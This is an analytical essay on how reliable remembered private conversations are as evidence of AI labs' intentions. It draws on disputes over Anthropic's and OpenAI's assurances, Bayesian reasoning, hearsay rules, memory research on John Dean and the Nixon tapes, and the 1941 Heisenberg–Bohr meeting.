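# Remembered Private Conversations as Evidence of What AI Labs Intend

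## What a remembered conversation can and cannot show

AI labs have often described their plans in private to funders, recruits and officials, and the people present sometimes disagree later about what they heard. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in the lab Anthropic, came away from talking to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable existing models. Anthropic employees have since said that no such commitment existed.

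People act on assurances like this one. Elon Musk gave $38 million to OpenAI while it was still a small non-profit. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, he meant the money to sustain a research lab that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI later built a for-profit business, which was valued at $852 billion by the end of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. People have also based career decisions on private impressions. Those who thought of joining Anthropic tried to learn how it would handle its releases, and they came away with differing answers. Governments are in a similar position. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced that leading labs had agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release, but nobody ever published the text of an agreement.

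The disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic involve a fairly small group of people. Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive; Greg Brockman, now its president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist until 2024; and others. Mira Murati was its chief technology officer when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023; he returned within days. Helen Toner sat on that board. ChinaTalk introduced her in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) as the interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues, including Jack Clark, who speaks for it on policy, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Amodei has fallen out with officials at the Pentagon, the US defence department, over what he told them about missile defence. The third big lab is Google DeepMind.

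Older disputes over remembered conversations are better documented, or at least more people have studied them. John Dean, the White House lawyer, testified against President Nixon in the Watergate scandal. Werner Heisenberg, a physicist in Germany's wartime atomic research, visited his old mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941. Nigel Lawson, then Britain's finance minister, briefed a group of journalists in 1988. James Comey, the FBI director whom President Trump dismissed in 2017, wrote memos of their meetings.

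### Five questions inside one complaint

Take an invented remark. Over dinner, the leader of a lab tells a funder: "We don't want to be the ones pushing the frontier." Three years later the lab releases the best model in the world, and the funder complains of a broken promise. That complaint runs together five questions:

1. What words did the leader speak?
2. What did those words mean in that conversation?
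3. What did the leader intend at the time?
4. Did the leader make a commitment, that is, an undertaking that others are entitled to rely on, or only describe a plan or a hope?
5. What does the lab intend now?

Evidence of what a speaker said is usually weak evidence of what they meant, and evidence of what they meant is usually weak evidence of whether they were sincere or made a promise. If a phone had recorded the whole dinner, nobody could doubt the words, but "pushing" might still refer to training a stronger model or to selling one. "The ones" might mean that the lab would not go first, leaving it free to follow a rival immediately. The meaning depends a good deal on what the funder had just asked. Even if the recording showed that the leader plainly meant the lab would not release a model stronger than any on the market, the leader may have been telling a rich guest what the guest wanted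 to hear. Or the leader may have been sincere without making a promise, just as someone who says they have no plans to move house has not promised to stay.

A person can also make a promise without intending to keep it. Notes by the committee that proposed the rules, printed with the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), discuss "verbal acts", statements that themselves change the legal rights of the parties. For these, a court considers whether the speaker made the statement and need not ask whether it was true. So a funder who wants to know whether a lab's leader promised them something can largely ignore the leader's state of mind. But to predict what the lab will do next, the funder mainly needs to know what the leader intended and whether that has changed since the conversation.

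AI labs can change their minds even about written pledges. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge from its published safety policy. Kaplan told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that the company "didn't really feel" that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Someone who knew the earlier policy's exact words could have made a fair case that they amounted to a commitment, but would still have been wrong about what Anthropic intended a little later. A half-remembered dinner conversation is a much worse guide to a lab's later intentions.

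The chance of error grows over the five steps, even if each one looks solid. Suppose the funder is 80% likely to be right about the words, 80% likely to be right about their meaning if the words are right, and so on. The chance that the funder is right at every step, from the dinner to the lab's present plans, is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. This is the probability that the funder's whole story holds, not the probability that the lab is holding back today, which it may be doing for reasons unrelated to the dinner.

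Musk's lawsuit raised a narrow, formal version of the fourth question. According to Fortune (2026), the judge and jurors had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's communications with Musk around the founding of OpenAI had established a formal "charitable trust", and then whether the two men had violated it. Altman and OpenAI answered that there had never been a promise to keep the company a non-profit permanently, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury did not decide any of this, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and the case ended, so OpenAI's win is not evidence of what its founders said to Musk.

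Sunak's announcement is a harder case, since even the first question has no public answer. He gave his version on stage at the end of an international summit, and the labs' side of the conversation stayed private. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, noted that "details were light". By spring 2024, the newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety had relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The newsletter took the episode as a strong sign that nobody should trust labs to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

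Readers who commented under the newsletter were less sure that there had been a commitment for the labs to break. One suspected that a vague session at the summit had turned into a pledge through retelling by the time journalists wrote about it. Another thought that the labs had likely made a verbal or handshake agreement and had violated its spirit, but no specific written commitment. This reader argued that if the labs had agreed to nothing, they would surely have told the reporters so. That argument has some force, but a company may also keep quiet to avoid contradicting a prime minister in public. Clark's remark is decent evidence of Anthropic's attitude in 2024 but poor evidence of what anybody agreed to in 2023, since people say the same sort of thing about promises they regret and promises they never made.

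### How far a reassurance should move anyone

A reader can calculate how much an account should change their belief in a claim. The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before hearing the account. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the account is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after hearing the account.

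Suppose a worried funder asks a lab's leader whether the lab will be careful. A sincere leader would give a reassuring answer with probability 0.9, and an insincere leader, who also wants the funder's money, would give the same answer with probability 0.7. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.29. A funder who began 50% confident that the leader was sincere would move to odds of 1.29 to 1, or about 56%, after hearing the reassurance.

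That figure assumes a perfect recording. Even with no doubt about the words, the funder has learned almost nothing about the leader's sincerity, because sincere and insincere leaders are nearly equally likely to say them. Whether a funder remembers a reassurance correctly therefore often makes a difference of only six percentage points.

The funder would have learned more from an evasive answer. On the same numbers, a sincere leader fails to reassure one time in ten and an insincere one three times in ten, so an evasive answer has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the funder's estimate that the leader is sincere from 50% to 25%. People tend to remember and retell comforting answers, and their accounts rarely include an awkward change of subject.

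The leader might instead say something against their own interest, such as telling the funder, unprompted, that the lab's safety team is too small and that the last release went out before the tests were finished. Few leaders, sincere or not, would volunteer this. If a sincere leader would do so with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a 50% probability that the leader is sincere rises to 86%. The same remark changes other starting probabilities as follows.

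| Belief in the leader's sincerity beforehand | After the reassurance (ratio 1.29) | After the costly admission (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 60% |
| 50% | 56% | 86% |
| 80% | 84% | 96% |

Most readers of a disputed account have only somebody's memory of the conversation, not a recording. Suppose the listener reports the remark 90% of the time when the leader did make it, and 10% of the time when the leader said something vaguer. A report of the reassurance then moves a 50% belief to 55% instead of 56%, while a report of the admission moves it to 71% instead of 86%. The admission loses more of its value as evidence because real admissions are rare. If only one insincere leader in twenty would make such a remark, a listener who wrongly reports it one time in ten will produce more false reports than true ones. Readers should therefore check the listener's accuracy most carefully when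 the reported remark would be the most informative.

The weak point in the reassurance example is the 0.7. A defender of private assurances could say that it is far too high, because lying to a powerful person's face is dangerous and a careful liar would stay vague. That objection has little force when the reassurance is vague, but more when it is specific. If the leader says that the lab will not release any model that beats the best one on the market until a competitor has done so, the funder can check, and can tell others. Perhaps 60% of sincere leaders would go that far and 20% of insincere ones. The ratio is then 3, which raises the probability that the leader is sincere from 50% to 75%. So the wording matters after all, and it is the part of a conversation that a listener is most likely to forget.

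### What makes a remark costly

Courts reached a similar view of admissions that could hurt the speaker, without the arithmetic. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* makes an exception for a statement so contrary to the speaker's financial interest, or so likely to expose the speaker to liability, that a reasonable person "would have made [it] only if the person believed it to be true". The speaker must be unavailable as a witness, which the Tenth Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, took to include people who have died, who claim a legal privilege, or who testify that they do not remember the subject. If the remark would expose the speaker to criminal liability, a party who offers it in a criminal case must also produce support for it, evidently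 because the drafters thought a confession can be too convenient for whoever reports it.

The rule does not carry over directly, because a lab leader is usually alive, available and ready to deny the remark. Its reasoning still applies, but whether a remark is against the speaker's interest depends on who is listening. "We will hold back our best models" would please a funder who worries about AI. Saying it to an investor who wants the highest return goes against the speaker's interest, so a reader should give it more weight there. Before weighing any private assurance, it helps to ask what the speaker wanted from the listener.

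Scholars of international relations study a related kind of cost, which speakers bear when they go back on their word. In a 2023 brief for CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, applied this work to AI. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down, and they describe four mechanisms. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building testing facilities. It can accept costs that fall due later, such as those of lasting verification of how data centres use their chips. Or it can take on upfront costs that it may recover over time, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

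A private assurance does badly on this list. It constrains the speaker only as far as the listener can punish a breach, and one listener with a disputed memory can do little unless they also hold votes or control the next round of funding. Talking at dinner also doesn't require anyone to build or pay for anything. A published pledge is harder to abandon, although Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 shows that a lab may still decide to do so. But anyone could compare Anthropic's old policy with its new one and ask Kaplan to explain the difference, whereas the funder at the dinner has no earlier text to point to.

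### How an honest account goes wrong

When two people give contradictory accounts of a conversation, often neither is lying, though readers of these disputes tend to assume that one of them is. An honest account can be wrong in at least four ways.

The listener may have misheard. For example, a leader says in a noisy restaurant that the lab does not plan to push the frontier much, and the listener misses the word "much". The listener may also hear the words correctly but misunderstand them, taking a description of this year's plan as a promise, or a polite "I completely understand your concern" as agreement. Or the listener may forget part of what was said. After two years, they might remember that the lab was going to be careful but have forgotten the condition that came with it ("as long as the others are").

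Later reinterpretation is the hardest of the four to notice. What a listener learns after a conversation changes what it seems to have meant. Before the lab's surprising release, the funder might have described the dinner as a friendly talk about strategy. Afterward, the funder remembers it as the evening the leader made a promise. The funder doesn't notice the change and sincerely believes the new account.

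The committee that proposed the American evidence rules wrote that a court judges a witness by "perception, memory, and narration". Mishearing and misreading are errors of perception, forgetting is an error of memory, and reinterpretation can distort both the memory and the telling. The committee noted that some writers add sincerity as a fourth factor, but it seemed to the committee only an aspect of the other three. In disputes about AI labs, it is more useful to consider sincerity separately, because showing that an account is mistaken does not show that anyone was dishonest.

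A leader who denies having made a promise is also relying on memory, often years later and after many similar conversations with other people. Leaders can forget a sentence that meant little to them but a great deal to the funder. A leader whose lab has changed course may also sincerely remember having always kept the option open. A denial therefore needs as much scrutiny as the claim it answers, and it usually comes from the person with more to lose. Several listeners who agree may outweigh a denial, but how far they do depends on whether they formed their impressions separately, which Lawson and the journalists came to dispute.

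Trials have tools for exposing such errors. The committee wanted witnesses to testify under oath, in the presence of those who must decide, and subject to cross-examination. Accounts of what a lab leader said in private mostly reach the public through interviews and forum comments, which meet none of these conditions, though Musk's trial was an exception. The committee did not think courts should throw out everything that falls short of the conditions. It remarked that when the choice is between imperfect evidence and none, only "clear folly" would lead anyone to do without. It is reasonable to treat a funder's recollection the same way, as evidence that can fail in known ways. One of those ways is forgetting, and researchers can measure how often it happens when a recording survives to compare with the memory. Nixon's tapes of his own office let them do this for John Dean.

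## John Dean and the Nixon tapes: how much of a conversation people remember

In June 1972 police arrested five men in the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. The men had planned to tap the telephones to help Nixon's re-election, and senior White House staff spent the following months hiding their own links to the burglary. John Dean, the president's counsel, had the job of containing the investigation. A year later he testified against the people he had been protecting, giving a Senate committee a 245-page statement that described dozens of meetings, some with Nixon himself. He wrote it without notes or a diary, using a file of newspaper cuttings to recall what he had been doing at the time of each story.

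Nixon repeatedly said that he had known nothing about the burglary. According to the U.S. Senate's history of the affair, Dean testified that the president had approved plans to cover up the White House's part in it. Then, on 16 July 1973, Alexander Butterfield, a former aide, revealed that Nixon secretly recorded his own conversations. CBS News' *Today In History* describes reels in the basement that captured every word spoken in the Oval Office while the president was there. Nixon fought to keep the tapes. When he saw that he would lose, he published transcripts of some of them, with a foreword insisting that they discredited Dean.

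The psychologist Ulric Neisser treated the transcripts as data from an unplanned memory experiment. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), he compared them with Dean's testimony about two meetings, the only two for which he had both testimony and an apparently unedited transcript. By then Nixon had resigned, and his most senior aides had gone to prison for doing what Dean said they had done. Neisser accepted that Dean had told the truth about the cover-up, but he wanted to know how much of the conversations Dean had remembered.

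### Two meetings in the Oval Office

On 15 September 1972 a grand jury indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior. Dean went to see Nixon that afternoon expecting praise, and testified that he got it at once. He said Nixon asked him to sit down, mentioned that Bob Haldeman, the chief of staff, had kept him posted, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean said he replied that others had done harder things and warned that the matter might one day unravel.

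Neisser found that "hardly a word" of this was true. Nixon opened by remarking that Dean had had quite a day, and said none of the things Dean attributed to him. Later he did praise Dean for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot that phrase. Dean had also assured the president that "nothing is going to come crashing down", rather than warning him. Psychologists often score a memory by dividing a conversation into idea units, the smallest pieces that carry a meaning of their own, and counting how many appear in the person's account. Dean had lost even the gist of the conversation, and Neisser thought he would score barely above zero for its opening.

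Dean was still right about what mattered most to the committee, that Nixon knew about the cover-up. On the tape, Dean and Haldeman discuss it freely in front of Nixon, who asks occasional questions and never seems surprised. The real conversation incriminated Nixon as badly as the one Dean described, so Dean had nothing to gain by inventing a different one. Neisser thought Dean was describing the meeting as it should have gone, with a grateful president and a far-sighted adviser, rather than lying.

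By March 1973 the burglars were demanding money for their silence. Dean arranged to see Nixon alone on 21 March to explain how bad things were. He prepared his report in advance, including a comparison of the scandal to a cancer, which he had adapted from a remark a colleague made the day before. His later testimony about the meeting was accurate in gist. Neisser attributed this to rehearsal, since Dean had delivered the report much as he planned it and had probably gone over it many times afterwards. Even so, Dean told the senators he had warned that the cancer would kill the president if nobody removed it, while on the tape he says only that there is a cancer "close to the Presidency" and that it is growing.

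Dean's testimony gave the wrong date for the most damaging part of that morning's conversation. Dean had told Nixon that the burglars would cost a million dollars over two years. In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting Among the President, John Dean*, Nixon answers "We could get that", and soon adds "you could get it in cash". Nixon returned to the subject several times, before and after Haldeman joined them. Dean told the senators he could "very vividly" recall Nixon rolling back his chair, leaning over to Haldeman and saying "A million dollars is no problem". But he placed the scene on 13 March, and the transcript of that day's meeting contains no such exchange. He also misdated one of his own jokes, about being better at laundering money next time, placing it on 13 March instead of 21 March.

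Dean may have moved other details from one meeting to another too. Under questioning he insisted that he had used the word "contained" in the September meeting, but it appears nowhere in that transcript, and neither does Nixon's invitation to sit down. Both have close matches on the tape of 21 March, which begins with Nixon telling Dean to "sit down, sit down" and on which Dean describes his "theory of containment". These are common expressions, so the match could be a coincidence, but Dean certainly placed other details in the wrong meeting.

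Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like these, which seem to be of one episode but are based on a series of similar ones. Dean remembered the million dollars because Nixon kept mentioning it, and the cancer because he had prepared the phrase and used it more than once. Over many meetings he had learned that Nixon wanted the cover-up to succeed and did not mind breaking the law for it. He expressed this true conclusion through scenes that had not happened, or had not happened that way. Neisser guessed that Dean's ambition had made him reconstruct more than most people would, and that a more dispassionate man might have remembered better.

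### Counting what people recall

Laboratory researchers can make the same comparison with many more people. They record two people talking and later ask each to write down everything they remember. They then divide the recording and the written accounts into idea units and match them up. This lets them measure completeness, the share of the conversation that a person reports, and accuracy, the share of the report that the speakers actually said.

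People remember little of a conversation even a few minutes later. Stafford and Daly (1984) had 128 people hold unstructured seven-minute conversations and tested them five minutes afterward. On average they recalled 10% of the idea units, with individuals ranging from 0% to 40%. Samp and Humphreys (2007) had people work through a problem together for five minutes and also tested them five minutes later. Other studies used longer delays. Ross and Sicoly (1979) waited three or four days, and Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) tested people immediately and again a month later.

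Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, tested memory for conversations held with a third person in the room. They recruited 20 groups of three people aged 18 to 25. In each group, two people talked for five minutes about music, television or living in Nashville while the third played computer chess within earshot. The three rotated until everyone had talked to everyone else. All three then watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics and took a surprise test, in which each person had ten minutes to write out each conversation.

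| Study | Delay | Share of idea units recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford and Daly | 5 minutes | 10% |
| Samp and Humphreys | 5 minutes | 14% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues | 20 minutes | 30% by the speaker, 23% by the person addressed, 12% by the overhearer |
| Ross and Sicoly | 3 to 4 days | 5.6% of their own, 2.6% of their partner's |
| Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey | 1 month | 4% (10% immediately) |

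The 2024 figures are higher than the older ones, perhaps because people had twice as long to write about each conversation as they had spent having it. Still, no participant recalled as much as half of a conversation they had taken part in less than an hour before. People usually remember their own contributions better than the other person's, but participants in the 1987 study recalled more of what their partners had said.

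Leaders accused of making a remark often say they don't remember it, and these numbers help show how much weight that denial deserves. Speakers in the 2024 experiment failed to recall 70% of their own idea units after 20 minutes. If a leader who never made the remark would always have no memory of it, then a lack of memory has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers a 50% belief that the leader made the remark to 41%. At the recall rate that Ross and Sicoly found after a few days, the ratio is about 0.94 and the belief falls only to 49%. A direct question would prompt the leader's memory better than a blank page does, so a real "I don't remember saying that" should count for somewhat more than this, but it is still weak evidence that the leader didn't say it.

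If other people who were present don't mention a remark, that is also only weak evidence that nobody made it. Only 2.9% of idea units were recalled by all three members of a group, and 54% were recalled by none of them. Two people who remember a meeting differently may simply have remembered different parts of it.

### Why the little that people recall is mostly right

People who wrote about these conversations forgot most of what was said but made up very little. Of the statements that Brown-Schmidt and colleagues could classify as right or wrong, 95% were right overall, and 92.5% of those by overhearers were right. Miller and colleagues (1996) had people discuss university course requirements for 15 to 20 minutes and found errors in 7% of what they recalled, counting remarks credited to the wrong person as errors.

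The likely reason is that people writing freely choose what to include. They tend to leave out what they are unsure of, which makes their accounts less complete but no less accurate. Specific questions can take that choice away. "What did she say when you asked about the next model?" prompts more memories than "What do you remember?", but it also brings out weaker ones, and a person who wants to be helpful may fill a gap with something plausible. More specific questions therefore tend to make accounts more complete but less accurate. A question that contains its own answer, such as "Did she promise not to release it?", may plant the promise in the person's memory.

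Howard Baker, a senator on the Watergate committee, publicly questioned Dean about exactly how Nixon had expressed pleasure that the indictments had stopped at Liddy. Dean first said he could not recall Nixon saying that nobody in the White House had been indicted. Pressed again, he admitted that the pleasure was "an inference of mine", based on Nixon's compliments. Baker kept asking for Nixon's words, and Dean finally said the president had told him he appreciated how difficult a job it had been. Baker asked whether this was close to the exact language, and Dean said yes, but the tape has no such sentence. Careful questioning had led Dean to replace his vaguest answer, which was also his most truthful, with a false quotation. Neisser thought the exchange probably made Dean more credible.

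The 95% figure also leaves out comments and extrapolations, which made up about 15% of everything the participants wrote. These were mostly thoughts they had had at the time or conclusions they had drawn from the conversation. The researchers excluded them because it is hard to call them accurate or inaccurate. Even with transcripts to check, two coders working separately on a sample of the accounts sometimes disagreed about whether a statement was an accurate recollection or an extrapolation. This matters a great deal for claims about what someone intended, because a funder's belief that a lab's leader "was committed to staying behind the frontier" could easily be one of those extrapolations, and there is no transcript of the dinner to check it against.

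### Errors that change what a speaker seems to have meant

Ross and Sicoly found a much higher error rate than the other studies. Only 56% of the statements that participants attributed to their partners were accurate. The most common mistakes were conclusions that participants had drawn but nobody had voiced, and things they had read before the conversation. Someone who talks to an AI company could easily make either mistake. A funder who reads a lab's essays about caution before dinner with its leader may later remember the leader making points from the essays. A funder who concludes from an hour of worried talk that the lab will hold back may remember hearing a promise to do so.

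A listener who remembers an inference as a statement may still preserve the speaker's meaning. If someone asks "Can you pass the salt?" and the listener remembers "Please pass the salt", the misquotation conveys the request better than the literal words do. Speakers often rely on listeners to infer what they leave unsaid. But when the speaker and listener dispute the meaning, a remembered inference only repeats the listener's interpretation as if the speaker had said it. Two listeners who drew the same conclusion from the same hint could both sincerely quote a sentence that nobody spoke.

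People also forget who said what. Dean told the senators that Nixon had brought up the former FBI director J. Edgar Hoover in connection with the bugging of Nixon's 1968 campaign, but it was Dean who had mentioned Hoover. In the 2024 experiment, people who had taken part in a conversation named the right speaker for about 96% of the ideas they recalled, and overhearers for 90%, but they were tested only 20 minutes later. As memory fades, people rely on their expectations. In experiments they tend to attribute a remark about the law to a lawyer rather than a doctor, so they might well attribute a remark about safety to the person in the room known for worrying about it.

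How a remark came about can matter as much as who made it. Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur (1999), in *The accuracy of mothers' memories of conversations with their preschool children*, asked mothers to interview their children about some play and tested the mothers' memory about three days later. The mothers remembered meaning better than wording. They had trouble recalling whether a child had volunteered a statement or only answered a question, and sometimes which of them had said something. Similarly, a funder might ask a lab leader, "So you'd never be the first to release something dangerous?" and hear "Right, of course," but three years later may remember an unprompted pledge. Knowing about the question would help a reader judge how much the leader meant by the answer.

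Pezdek and Prull (1993) found that people recognised sexually explicit remarks better than ordinary ones, especially when the remarks were out of place, and that the advantage was still there five weeks later. People also remember jokes and other out-of-place comments better. A listener is therefore more likely to remember a leader's admission that a release went out before the tests were finished than a polite reassurance, and the admission is also better evidence. But striking remarks can still be forgotten, as Nixon's compliment about the leaks was. When people do remember one, they may remember only roughly how it went. Dean's "no problem" fairly summarised Nixon's attitude to the million dollars but did not quote him accurately.

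### Delay, confidence and repetition

Forgetting is fastest at first and then slows. An account given a week after a meeting probably omits most of what an account given an hour afterwards would have contained, while accounts given two and three years later may differ little. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy also declines. Several studies of witnesses found that it holds up well because people stop reporting what they can no longer remember, but those studies mostly concern events and people's appearance. Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey studied conversations and found that after a month participants recalled less, drew more inferences and made more mistakes. Their result seems the better guide to a disputed conversation. None of these experiments on conversation waited longer than five weeks, whereas many of the disputes over AI labs concern meetings from years before.

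Jarrett (2006), in *How seeing a conversation helps people remember what was said*, described an experiment in which 80 students either watched a video of two people planning a theft or heard only the sound. Four days later, those who had only listened recalled less of the gist and reported more things that nobody had said. All the students recalled exact words poorly, even those tested after 15 minutes. An account of a phone call therefore probably deserves a little more doubt than an account of a meeting in person.

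A witness's confidence is weak evidence that a memory is accurate. Dean's detailed testimony earned him the nickname "the human tape recorder", and he told the senators he had a good memory and could recall "the gist of a conversation". He did not recall the gist of the 15 September conversation, though he presumably believed what he said. Signs of doubt are more useful. People tend to hedge or hesitate when they produce something false, so if a witness says "I think he said something like" about one remark and quotes another without hesitation, the second is somewhat more likely to be accurate. Repeated questioning can remove these signs, as it did when Baker pressed Dean.

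People may also trust accounts of conversations too much. Duke, Lee and Pager (2007), in *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words*, argued that testimony about conversations causes more wrongful convictions in the United States than mistaken eyewitness identification does. They noted that eyewitness identification is central to only about 3% of felony trials, while most contested prosecutions rely on an account of what the defendant said or heard. They also argued that jurors believe these accounts more readily than eyewitness identifications, and that the accounts are more often wrong. Little research on conversational testimony existed at the time, so their comparison rests partly on argument, but they are surely right that courts test a witness's memory of a face more carefully than memory of a sentence.

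A reader should trust an account less if it changes between retellings. Stanley and Benjamin (2016) found that details which appear in some retellings but not others are more likely to be wrong, and that people whose accounts vary a lot are less accurate even about the details they repeat. A consistent account deserves only slightly more trust, because each telling shapes the next. When Baker asked about the September meeting, Dean began "As I tried to describe in my statement" and then gave almost the same account as before. Neisser suspected that Dean was remembering the statement rather than the meeting. People also fit a story to their purpose and audience, according to *Retelling Is Not the Same as Recalling*, and may later remember the fitted version.

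### Do students' chats predict memory for important meetings?

A defender of remembered conversations can fairly object that the students were chatting about television, with nothing at stake and no reason to expect a test. A person who meets the head of an AI lab to decide whether to give or withhold millions of dollars will listen harder. Brown-Schmidt and colleagues made a similar point about their own experiment, noting that people might remember a confession to a crime far better than small talk, and that an overhearer who realises a remark is important may try to remember it.

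When Senator Inouye doubted that anyone could recall so much, Dean replied that a meeting with the president is a momentous occasion and that people tend to remember it. The tape of 15 September is strong evidence against this argument. It was Dean's first long meeting with Nixon, on a day of triumph for him, and he got its opening almost entirely wrong. The meeting's importance may even have distorted his memory, if Neisser was right that Dean's hopes for the meeting replaced his memory of it. Some people who talk to lab leaders badly want to hear that the lab will be careful, and they could likewise remember hearing it when they didn't.

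Bruck and colleagues warned half of the mothers in their study beforehand that they were taking part in a memory experiment and should try to remember both the meaning and the exact words. The warning made no difference on any measure. In the 1987 experiment, by contrast, people's expectations about a memory test did affect how much they reported and what kind of thing. Neither study tested memory of anything like a meeting about the future of a company. Trying to remember may help a little, but writing things down soon afterwards, as Comey did, is a better safeguard.

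People with experience in public life also misremember what was said. Hope and Gabbert (2019), in *Who said what and when*, mention the American newsreader Brian Williams, who had an entirely false memory of conversations with soldiers in Iraq, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who misremembered a speech that President Bush gave to Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such cases attract attention because they are embarrassing, so they do not show how often prominent people make these mistakes. They do show that people who speak for a living can sincerely give an account that differs greatly from the actual words.

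### What Dean's case supports

Dean's testimony deserves trust about the general situation and about the gist of anything that he or Nixon had repeated or that he had rehearsed, but little trust about wording, dates, or who raised a subject. The parts that flatter him, such as the praise he received and the warnings he gave, are especially doubtful. People who have since fallen out with an AI lab often say they warned its leaders early. Some certainly did, but Dean sincerely remembered warning Nixon on a day when he had reassured him.

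Much of Dean's accuracy also came from knowing Nixon's White House well. He had attended dozens of meetings there and helped run the cover-up, so he filled gaps in his memory with things that were typically true. A colleague who worked beside a lab's leader for years could do the same. If they report that the leader kept telling people what they wanted to hear, the report can still be right even if they misremember what happened on particular days. A funder who had one dinner with the leader lacks that experience and will fill any gaps with their hopes, things they have read, or what the lab has done since.

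A claim that a leader made a commitment is harder to support in this way than a claim about the leader's character. It depends on what the leader promised, under what conditions, and often on a specific exchange at one meeting. Dean got such details wrong, though he was right about the president.

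## Heisenberg's visit to Bohr in 1941: how historians test late accounts

Nobody recorded the private talk between Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr, so historians cannot check either man's memory against a tape, as Neisser checked Dean's. They have letters, drafts and recollections, most from more than ten years later. Historians, physicists and a playwright have argued over this evidence for decades, in what is probably the best-known dispute about what a leader of a dangerous technical programme said in private.

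In the 1920s Bohr and Heisenberg had worked out much of quantum mechanics together, and Heisenberg had been almost a member of Bohr's family. In September 1939 the German army began a project on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and Heisenberg became its chief theorist. A fission bomb needs either uranium-235, a rare form that is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor can make. By the summer of 1941 Heisenberg's group believed a reactor would work. Bohr, in occupied Denmark, had heard only rumours. Heisenberg arrived in Copenhagen on Monday 15 September with a younger colleague, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, to lecture at a German cultural institute. He and Bohr spoke alone at some point before he left the following Sunday.

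### The accounts that survive

Heisenberg wrote a letter to his wife, Elisabeth, over three nights of the visit. Her estate released it in 2003, and Thomas Powers, an American writer whose book *Heisenberg's War* defends Heisenberg, introduced it in The New York Review of Books. Heisenberg wrote nothing in it about atomic weapons. He described sitting alone with Bohr until after midnight on one evening. On another, when the talk turned to politics, it fell to him "to defend our system." On the last evening he played a Mozart sonata and Bohr read aloud.

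Bohr's side begins with a short note from March 1954 in his son Erik's handwriting, published by the archive as *Notes in Erik Bohr's handwriting, 1954*. It mentions a confidential report from Heisenberg about German preparation of atomic weapons, and Bohr's immediate attempt to pass that report to England through Sweden.

In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk published *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, a history of the atomic scientists, and then asked Heisenberg for more about Copenhagen. Heisenberg replied in January 1957, in the second of the letters that the Heisenberg Society has published as *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*. He recalled an evening walk with Bohr near Ny-Carlsberg in Copenhagen, where he spoke only in allusions because German agents were watching Bohr. In his account, he asked whether physicists were right to work on uranium in wartime, and Bohr asked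 whether he really believed fission could produce weapons. Heisenberg said it could in principle, but only with a huge technical effort, which one could hope nobody would manage during the war. Heisenberg thought Bohr was so shocked that he took this as news of great German progress. Heisenberg then asked whether physicists everywhere might agree not to attempt a bomb, and Bohr thought the idea hopeless.

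Bohr read an extract from this letter in the Danish edition of Jungk's book and drafted an angry answer. Rollins College reproduces the draft in English as *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, although Bohr wrote it in late 1957 or early 1958. He wrote that they had talked in his room at his institute, and that Heisenberg had spoken "in vague terms" but left him with the "firm impression" that Germany was doing everything it could, under Heisenberg's leadership, to develop atomic weapons. Bohr never sent the letter and was still redrafting it in 1962, the year he died. His family had meant to keep the papers closed until 2012 but released them in February 2002, after Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen* made the meeting famous. Finn Aaserud, the archive's director, introduced them in *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*.

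Relatives and colleagues reported what the two men had told them. Bohr's son Aage wrote in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* (1967) that his father had said little and had the impression that Heisenberg thought atomic weapons could decide a long war. Stefan Rozental, a colleague of Bohr's whom Frayn quotes in The New York Review of Books (2002), remembered how excited Bohr was afterwards, and that Bohr quoted Heisenberg as saying he was taking part "in the firm belief that it can be done". Elisabeth Heisenberg wrote in a memoir nearly forty years after the visit that her husband had wanted to signal that Germany neither would nor could build a bomb.

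### Testing each account

Source criticism is the set of tests that historians apply to a document or testimony before they rely on it. They ask when the author made it, how the author got the information, what the author stood to gain and who the author expected to read it. They also look for statements that go against the author's interests and for agreement with documents made for other purposes. An account can do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

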